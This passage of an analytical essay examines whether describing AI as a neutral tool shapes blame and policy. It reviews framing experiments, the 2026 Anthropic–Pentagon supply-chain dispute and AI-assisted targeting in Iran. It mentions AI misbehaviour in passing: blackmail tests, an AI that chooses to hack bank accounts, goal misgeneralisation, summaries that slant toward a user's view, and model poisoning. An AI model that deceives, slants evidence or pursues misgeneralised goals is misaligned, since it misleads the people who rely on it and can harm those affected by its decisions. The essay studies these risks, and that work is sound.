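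Even a large gap would not show whether the neutral wording or the preoccupation with misuse came first. Comparing successive editions of the same document would help. If a ministry dropped the neutral description in one edition and began to name model failures only in the next, the order would at least fit the critics' account. If it named the failures first, perhaps after an incident or a briefing, the new wording would look more like a result of the change in coverage than its cause.

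## Experiments on how wording changes readers' views of AI

Experimenters test whether wording itself affects readers by randomly giving similar people different versions of a text and asking everyone the same questions.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report that called crime in a fictional city either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version more often proposed catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version more often proposed social reform. Gerard Steen and colleagues later ran similar experiments, added a version without a metaphor, and found no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with new data in which the effect reappeared.

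Grammar may also affect blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, recount an experiment about a small fire at a table. Some readers were told that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more of the cost, and another team has since replicated the result. In the sentence "the system finds targets", the machine has the grammatical role that Mrs Smith had, so readers might also assign it some of the blame.

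### Blame for a single incident

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine-learning program for $432,500. The Paris art collective Obvious received all the money, although it had apparently reused code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* About 320 online workers read a story about how such a picture is made. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist acting independently. Participants then rated each party's responsibility and divided $400,000 among the humans, as an award if the picture had sold well or a fine if it had broken copyright law.

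Readers of the agent version gave the AI more responsibility and the artist less, but they also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. They divided the money in the same way. In the invented case of the major and the clinic, the result suggests that describing the AI as an agent rather than a tool would shift some responsibility from the major to the developer. This supports the critics' view that calling AI a tool keeps attention on the user.

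However, the AI made its own decisions in one story, while an artist operated it in the other, so readers may have responded to that difference as well as to the wording. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects.

Petersen and Almor kept the facts more nearly constant. In their story, a language model called Dr. A.I. gave dangerous health advice, and many patients ended up in hospital. One version made the AI the agent of the sentences, and the other made it an instrument. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and remembered the story well enough. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

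Average ratings did not differ between the versions. Differences appeared only in regression models, which suited the data better because many answers clustered at the ends and middle of the scale. In those models, agent wording lowered ratings of the company's responsibility, especially among students with more experience of AI, and raised ratings of the AI's responsibility only among those with little experience. Both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.036 and p = 0.032). The median student rated their experience at 10 out of 100, so the findings about experienced users depend on relatively few people. In related research on robots, factory workers saw a robot as more human when a text gave it a name and called it patient, but a later study of technology students did not find this.

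The results of the art and medical experiments seem to conflict on developers. With agent wording, readers assigned more responsibility to the technologist in the art experiment but less to the company in the medical one. Agent wording may reduce the responsibility of whoever would otherwise have most of it, which was the artist in the first experiment and the company in the second. If so, tool wording would favour the developer in a military incident, where the commander usually answers for the outcome, while agent wording would favour the developer of a consumer product, as Brookings warned.

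Changing the facts of a story has a much larger effect than changing its wording. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American volunteers a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The ratings hardly changed when the AI, wanting more influence over society, also chose the goal.

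These volunteers readily distinguished misuse from harm that originated with the model when they were told who had chosen what. Officials whose briefings describe only malicious users do not get that information. In a further experiment, adding the developer to the story led participants to give the user a smaller causal role, but did not reduce the role they gave the AI. Naming the developer in a document might therefore do more to widen responsibility than replacing "tool" with "agent".

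### Rewriting whole articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the neutral-tool framing. They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix, then shortened each set to seven or eight pages and edited it into two versions. The anthropomorphic version attributed human abilities to the AI and described it as the one acting. The other used more mechanical verbs or presented the AI as "an instrument or tool used by people".

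For example, readers of the agent version were told that nobody fully understands how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do". In the tool version, the wording was "the mechanisms behind them". To check whether one reading session could change people's views at all, the researchers had another group read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests.

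The researchers collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 from Americans without a background in computing. They kept those from the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Of these people, 366 had read an agent version, 352 a tool version and 97 the warning text.

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. They also gave their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, how much harm testing could prevent, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether AI was good for society. For each question, the researchers compared the average change among readers of the agent version with that among readers of the tool version.

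They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses: here, that the wording has no effect and that it has some effect. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results are seven times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does.

Hou and colleagues treated factors above 3 as moderate evidence, factors above 10 as strong evidence, and anything below 3 in either direction as inconclusive. The table's three middle columns give the factor in favour of no difference between the agent and tool versions. The last column compares answers before and after the warning text.

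| Question | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined | Warning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 | 4.83 for no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 | 3.27 for no change |
| AI's responsibility | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 | Inconclusive |
| Loss of control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 | Inconclusive |
| Value of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 | 36.87 for a change |
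| Replacement of human workers | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 | 7.01 for no change |
| Effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 | 147,324 for a change |

The combined results for both technologies gave moderate evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. An earlier experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues also found no overall effect of anthropomorphic wording on trust in AI products.

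The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which matter most to an army that wants intelligence summaries. On loss of control, the factor was only 1.94. Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale among readers of the agent version and by 0.41 among readers of the tool version. Critics of the tool framing would predict a larger fall among readers of the tool version, but for recommendation systems the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction.

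Agreement probably fell in every group because participants considered mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Every group saw the same statements, so the comparison between wordings is still fair.

The change complicates the result for the warning text, because Hou and colleagues compared its readers only with their own earlier answers. Their agreement fell by 0.14 points, while agreement in the other four groups fell by between 0.29 and 0.75. The warning may therefore have increased concern about losing control, and the harder questions may have hidden the increase. The result for AI's effect on society does not have this problem, because that question stayed the same. Ratings fell by 0.40 points among readers of the warning and rose slightly in the other groups.

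A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of the scale, or half a point on the five-point questions, as a small but meaningful effect. When they assumed effects half as large, the factor for the question on loss of control with language models dropped to 1.09, which is practically no evidence either way. They could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a point on that question.

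Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, and the researchers counted the anthropomorphic phrases they used. Readers of the warning used more of these phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, is inconclusive by their own standard. For articles about language models, they found strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 17.96) that using agent or tool wording made no difference to how people wrote.

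Both versions told readers that nobody fully understands large models. A real strategy that calls AI a tool might leave this out, and Entman counts omission as part of framing. Hou and colleagues tested the effect of wording while giving both groups the same information, so their result does not show that leaving information out is harmless.

### Describing a machine as autonomous

In four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In some versions Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, while in others it could not act independently. Some experiments also varied whether Corion was sentient (able to sense and feel).

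In the first experiment, readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, while readers of the other version rated it at 12. Readers of the autonomous version also considered AI in general more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect that was smaller still in the last and largest experiment. Support for banning advanced AI did not change significantly in any of the three experiments that varied autonomy.

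Describing Corion as sentient had less consistent effects. It increased both perceived harm and support for bans in one experiment, reduced support for bans in the next, and affected neither in the last.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, in a representative American survey from 2023, that people who consider AI risky tend to support regulating it. This is compatible with Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment, in which the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was about 0.5. If perceived harm fully explained that correlation, an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm would raise support by only about 0.14 standard deviations, too little for an experiment with 254 people to detect reliably. The policy questions also covered only bans, and someone who worries about an autonomous assistant may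 only want it tested.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether people think these weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. A document that reported a system's failure rate might therefore change readers' views even if it called the system a tool throughout.

### Is attention a fixed pool?

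The critics often assume that people have a fixed amount of attention, so that each page they read about terrorists makes them less concerned about models that mislead their users. Others make the same assumption when they complain that warnings of human extinction distract the public from bias and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style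 of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The existential headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

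One result suggested that existential headlines distract readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

This is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of attention to divide among AI risks. It bears less directly on the neutral-tool framing, because Hoes and Gilardi's immediate harms included both misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and system faults, such as bias. They also tested whether warnings about AI escaping control reduce concern about present harms, whereas critics of the neutral-tool framing fear an effect in the opposite direction.

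Freire and colleagues note that the finding does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. Institutions have fixed resources, at least in the short term. An official can worry about both hackers and slanted summaries, but a laboratory with ten testers cannot assign all ten to each problem full-time.

Even if an institution changed its spending, the wording might not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the release of ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then raised concern about existential risk. That would reverse the supposed order, in which talk of existential risk attracts investment. Similarly, a series of cyberattacks could lead a ministry both to spend more on stopping misuse and to write more about AI as a tool for attackers.

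### Why the results differ

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If Petersen and Almor's 122 students were evenly split, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation between the two versions. Hou and colleagues had about 350 readers for each wording and could detect differences less than half that size. Small studies that find an effect are also more likely to overestimate it. But Epstein and colleagues had about 160 readers per version and preregistered their main analyses, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance.

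The participants' task probably matters more. Epstein's participants, like Petersen and Almor's, judged the incident they had just read about, whereas Hou's read general articles and then judged new incidents, which were the same for everyone. Wording may therefore affect blame for a specific incident without changing people's general views about AI. If so, careful wording would matter more in an inquiry's report on the clinic than in a national AI strategy.

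Readers' views on blame also don't show which risks they would prioritise, since a reader can blame the major and still want the model tested. None of these experiments asked participants to choose between precautions against misuse and precautions against a model's own faults, the choice critics think the wording distorts.

Some of the clearest effects came from changes in content. Carro and Lagnado's participants responded to who had chosen the crime, and Hou's participants responded to extracts about the dangers of AI. When the facts stayed nearly the same, the effects were small, inconsistent or absent. A document that leaves out model failures may therefore mislead readers more than one that calls AI a tool but describes the failures.

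### Experiments on officials and officers

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, who may respond differently from officials. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries about national security decisions, defends surveying the general public. It argues that public preferences are often a good guide to those of elites, particularly when there is no reason to expect a difference, and that elites did not yet have decades of experience with AI.

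That argument was stronger in 2023. Armed forces have since adopted more decision-support systems, and Petersen and Almor's results tentatively suggest that experience changes how people respond to wording. There is little direct evidence about officials, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found few earlier surveys of political elites.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on officials. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send all of the American state legislators, about 7,300 people, one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error, or growing competition with China. Others offered expert information, and a control version only introduced the think tank. Each email also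 invited the legislator to a webinar, and the researchers measured engagement by counting clicks, registrations and attendance.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emails containing stories increased legislators' engagement by 34 per cent compared with a control email, and emails containing expert information increased it by 28 per cent. Regardless of party, legislators engaged as much with ethical and social issues as with economic and geopolitical ones. This suggests that politicians pay attention to AI even when no one mentions a foreign rival. But a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the emails differed in content as well as wording.

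In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems whose features varied at random. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines. Samotin (2026) tested whether 236 West Point cadets rely too much on AI recommendations or distrust them too readily. Neither experiment tested the effect of calling the same system a tool or an agent.

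Officials also encounter wording differently from volunteers. Hou's participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, whereas an official may read the same phrase for years, copy it into contracts and teach it to new staff. Hou and colleagues note that small effects might matter more with repeated exposure. These effects might also fade, because officials hear other descriptions from engineers, suppliers and colleagues.

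Wording can also affect decisions through procedures, without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose an accident form lists only two causes, "operator error" and "equipment fault". An investigator who knows that AI models have dispositions would still have to record a model's slanted summary under one of these headings, and the office might then never count such cases.

A more direct experiment would give procurement officers three versions of the clinic incident. The first would call the model a tool, the second would call it an agent, and the third would call it a tool but add that it omits contrary reports more often when the user states a view. Each officer would then divide 100 hours of work between training staff, blocking hostile users and testing the model.

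If the wording matters, officers who read the tool version should divide the hours differently from those who read the agent version. If missing information matters more, the added sentence should have a larger effect than the change in wording. Because the total number of hours is fixed, officers would also have to choose between precautions, as they must when they plan a budget.

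## What defence and safety institutions bought, tested and restricted

Officials also choose between precautions outside experiments, when they sign contracts, pay for tests and exclude suppliers. If describing AI as a neutral tool leads institutions to neglect risks that originate in the model, that neglect should be visible in these decisions. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the most useful case because both sides had to give their reasons in court.

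### The break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Department of War cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

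In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. Hegseth's January memorandum then required such wording in every AI contract, and on 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

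Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. On 3 March Hegseth made the label formal under two laws.

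The department still kept using Claude. By 28 February, American forces were attacking Iran, with Claude helping to select targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department could not "just rip out" the software, according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says* (2026). In mid-March, the department's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition away from Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 4 March, the day after the formal label, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

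Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought some of the government's conduct did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. She pointed to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the continued talks about a contract, and later discussions about working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The use of Claude in Iran is weaker evidence of what officials feared, because a department at war may keep using a supplier it distrusts until it has a replacement.

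### Who decides, and whether the model is ready

Anthropic and the Pentagon were having two arguments at once. One was about authority, and it could have arisen even if the model never made a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reported that Michael called the company's limits undemocratic and refused to let any one company "dictate a new set of policies" beyond those Congress had passed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but would not supply Claude for the two excluded purposes.

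The other argument was about reliability, a model-originated risk that Anthropic, as Claude's developer, was best placed to judge. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

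The limit on surveillance had a different basis. Anthropic mainly feared that a government customer could misuse a model that worked. It also said Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's side of the dispute therefore involved worries about both users and models.

Hegseth's recorded answer on reliability was about authority. At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Michael's reply was more substantial. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he came to see the restrictions as an irrational obstacle after a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. He said the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of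 autonomy according to the risk.

There is a good case for grading autonomy in this way. A system that intercepts a missile in space may have seconds to act and no civilians nearby, so people might tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a system choosing buildings to bomb. But the approach works only if somebody measures the error rate in each setting, because otherwise officials would be guessing when they set levels of risk.

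A contract could have separated the two arguments with a clause such as: "The department alone decides on lawful uses. It will not let the model select and engage targets without human approval until its own testers have measured how often the model chooses wrongly and a named official has accepted that error rate." The supplier would have no veto under this clause, and the department would still have to find out whether the model was ready.

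Anthropic's limits on use would have been a weak safeguard against an unreliable model because they were promises by the customer. The company could not see how the department used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and could not technically block a forbidden use. It was trying to manage a fault in the model by restricting the user, the remedy that critics usually associate with the neutral-tool framing.

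### Objections to what Claude had learned

Pentagon officials did object to preferences that training had put into the model. In a CNBC interview on 12 March, Michael complained that Claude's constitution carried a "different policy preference", which he said would "pollute" the supply chain and might leave soldiers with ineffective weapons or protection. The Bridge Chronicle's *Pentagon CTO Warns Anthropic's Claude AI Could 'Pollute' US Military Supply Chain* reports that he thought the preference could affect critical systems.

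This complaint is incompatible with the belief that AI is a neutral tool. Michael was describing a disposition that he thought dangerous enough to justify excluding the supplier. His four-page memorandum of 2 March contained the government's whole written rationale for the label. It also mentioned "hidden biases" and "drift", the latter meaning that a model's performance might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

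However, Michael was worried about a different kind of risk than the critics are. The constitution expresses what Anthropic wants, so the developer chose any preference that comes from it, while nobody chose a tendency to leave out evidence that contradicts a major's hunch. Michael's "hidden biases" could in principle include both, but he wrote about them as something that "a hostile party" might have put in the model.

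The department can remove the danger of a hostile supplier by changing suppliers, but if the danger is what training does to models in general, the replacement may have the same fault or a worse one. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose workings its users cannot inspect. The government had therefore given no reason to expect its other models to be free of hidden biases.

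The record also contained little evidence that anyone had measured the dispositions at issue. Testers could have checked whether soldiers could rely on Claude by giving it several hundred lawful military tasks and counting how often it refused or did them badly. Michael did not explain in his memorandum why tests before deployment would fail to reveal drift or bias. The one documented refusal problem occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, where an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied.

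Justice Department lawyers said in court that one of the two labels would not stop a contractor from using Claude "as a tool to write software" for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. This position fits badly with a fear of hidden biases, because a model with a harmful disposition could put faults into that software. The lawyers may simply have been reading the statute narrowly, since they added that the department could forbid such work by other means.

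### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws with similar names for the risk but different definitions of it, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
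| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the label was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage. The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in future updates, and government lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning". Evidence that the government did not rebut showed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic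 cannot access it. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one.

The D.C. Circuit took the updates more seriously. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the majority's view that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also cited what they called the sobering prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

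Both courts were right about the technology. A deployed model stays the same, and the next version may behave differently. But an unchanged model can still behave unexpectedly in a situation that nobody tested. For example, the agent ran past the coin after researchers moved it, even though the agent itself had not changed.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were together reason enough for the label. Every large model is unpredictable, so only the distrust could explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

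The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the 2018 law covers deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that a supplier who openly enforces its terms is not doing that. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn the law into a way to pressure contractors. Under the ruling, a supplier that thinks its model is unfit for some military use can still say so, but it takes a larger risk if it writes the warning into the contract as a restriction, and some suppliers may prefer to say nothing.

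On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

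### What drove the dispute

The tool view may have influenced how the dispute began, because the demand for "all lawful uses" treats AI as equipment whose purpose the user alone chooses. But armed forces want control over everything they buy, so they might have made the same demand without that view. A general would reject a contract that let a lorry maker choose the roads or a private security firm choose which orders to follow, even though nobody thinks guards are neutral tools.

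The evidence for other causes is stronger. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of it. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected that explanation and thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Neither court attributed the decision to a belief that models have no tendencies.

Dependence on one supplier also mattered. Michael said that discovering how heavily the department relied on Anthropic's AI came as a shock and led to the break, according to Ma (2026) in Fortune. A buyer in that position would look for more suppliers whatever it thought about how models behave.

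The law also shaped what officials wrote. To use either statute, Hegseth had to identify somebody who might tamper with a product, so his staff had a legal reason to describe Claude's behaviour as something a hostile company could manipulate. Neither statute seems well suited to a harmful tendency that nobody intended, because there is no saboteur and arguably no manipulator. The department could have dealt with that through ordinary testing and procurement. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department chose a rarely used statute over the usual ways of ending a contract.

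### Testing under a 30-day deadline

The Pentagon does test how models behave. According to evidence in the California case, cloud companies and the department examine each new version of Claude that Anthropic supplies before it enters service. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. Such a test would catch the major's slanted summariser if the testers varied what the user seemed to believe, but the model would probably pass if every prompt were neutral.

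The department may not have enough testers. In May 2025, months before the January memorandum, Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The cut affected the testing of ships and aircraft as well as software, so it is poor evidence of any particular belief about AI.

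*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026, after the memorandum, the department raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The department did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. If each company released a new model every two months, testers would have 48 models a year to examine, nearly one a week, and the memorandum calls for each new model to be in use within 30 days.

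With eight suppliers, the department depends less on any one company's training decisions. The department could also run the same task on several models and investigate where they disagreed. But models can share a fault, particularly if their developers train them in similar ways, and comparing eight models takes more staff than testing one.

The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules, including those on testing. Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of such barriers long overdue, but object that the department lacks the staff and facilities needed for wide adoption. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects and has not announced how they are progressing.

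They argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. They also warn that officers may make the opposite mistake and defer to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates. To show how widely reliability varies, they cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models have replaced those, but the range shows why a buyer needs results for its own tasks.

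National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dated 5 June, made assurance one of its four pillars and called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The last two words are about whether a model does what people want, so it is difficult to blame the wording for these shortages. But Kane and Chaudhry found that the memorandum named no office to do the work and directed no money to it, while requiring the department to deploy new models within a month. The rush to deploy models explains this better than a belief that AI is a neutral tool, because officials who thought AI was steerable by nature would have had no need to ask for steerability.

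### The watchdog review of October 2026

Well-worded policies did not guarantee good practice before 2026 either. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of AI projects at the Pentagon. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told GAO that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

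This shows an institution falling short on AI safety, but it may not support the case against the neutral-tool framing. Since 2020, the department's principles have required ways to detect unintended behaviour. If projects ignored that requirement, the policy was poorly carried out, and better wording would have made little difference.

As Eisner summarises it, the finding is about adherence to guidelines, and does not establish that any of the weapons behaved in unintended ways. A project that broke the guidelines by skipping tests that would reveal a misgeneralised goal would directly support the critics, but one that broke them by keeping poor records, for example, would not.

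A target-recognition system could misgeneralise as the convoy planner did, by learning to look for the snow around the enemy vehicles in its training photographs. Immaculate records would not guarantee that a project caught this error before fielding the system, and a badly documented project might still catch it. To judge whether the department deals with model-originated risk, an auditor would need to ask each project team which failures it had tried to provoke and what it found.

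### Targeting in Iran

The campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, gave Congress a more urgent reason to ask about AI. Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps officers manage targets. Kane and Chaudhry, drawing on press reports, write that it generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon counted 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

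A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That pace alone does not rule out careful review, because many people can work at once. If each target took ten minutes to review, about seven reviewers working at any given moment could keep up. But ten minutes may be enough to read a summary and too little to read the reports behind it. In the invented clinic case, the major would have approved the strike just as readily after ten minutes with the model's summary as after one minute.

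On 16 September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that people have less time to intervene as AI takes on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets. They saw the problem mainly as one of speed, which can arise even with careful operators and working software, because accurate recommendations can still arrive faster than people can check them.

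Their concern undermines a common defence of the tool view, that a human always makes the final decision. Commanders who have no time to examine a recommendation hardly control the tool, even though the rule of responsibility makes them answerable for the strike. The rule would help Congress assign blame but would do little to prevent the next mistake.

The hearing took place after a deadly strike on a school in Iran, which had already cast doubt on the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. Such a strike could happen with or without a model's involvement. The database might still have listed the building as a military site because people had failed to update it. The reviewers might have had the correct information but no time to read it. Or a model might have processed evidence that the building was a school and omitted it from its output.

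Investigators could tell these apart by checking first what the source files contained on the day of the strike, then how long each reviewer had the target on screen. If the files mentioned a school and a model had summarised them, investigators could give the same files to the same version of the model many times and count how often the summary left out the school. They could do this only if the department had kept the files, the prompt and that version of the model, so a department that replaces its models every month needs a rule for storing the old ones.

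An inquiry that looked only at speed might recommend more reviewers or a slower pace. Both are sensible and would catch some slanted summaries, because reviewers with more time can open the original reports. But the model would still tend to slant its summaries, and the problem would reappear in the next hurried campaign.

### Renamed safety institutes and the Super Intelligence Office

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. On paper, the new name and remit focus the institute on malicious people, which is what the critics fear.

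Much of what the institute published in 2024, when its name still included the word "safety", concerned misuse. Its first major results, in May, covered whether models could help with chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, how well they carried out tasks as agents, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. Its joint tests with its American counterpart later that year similarly emphasised capabilities and safeguards.

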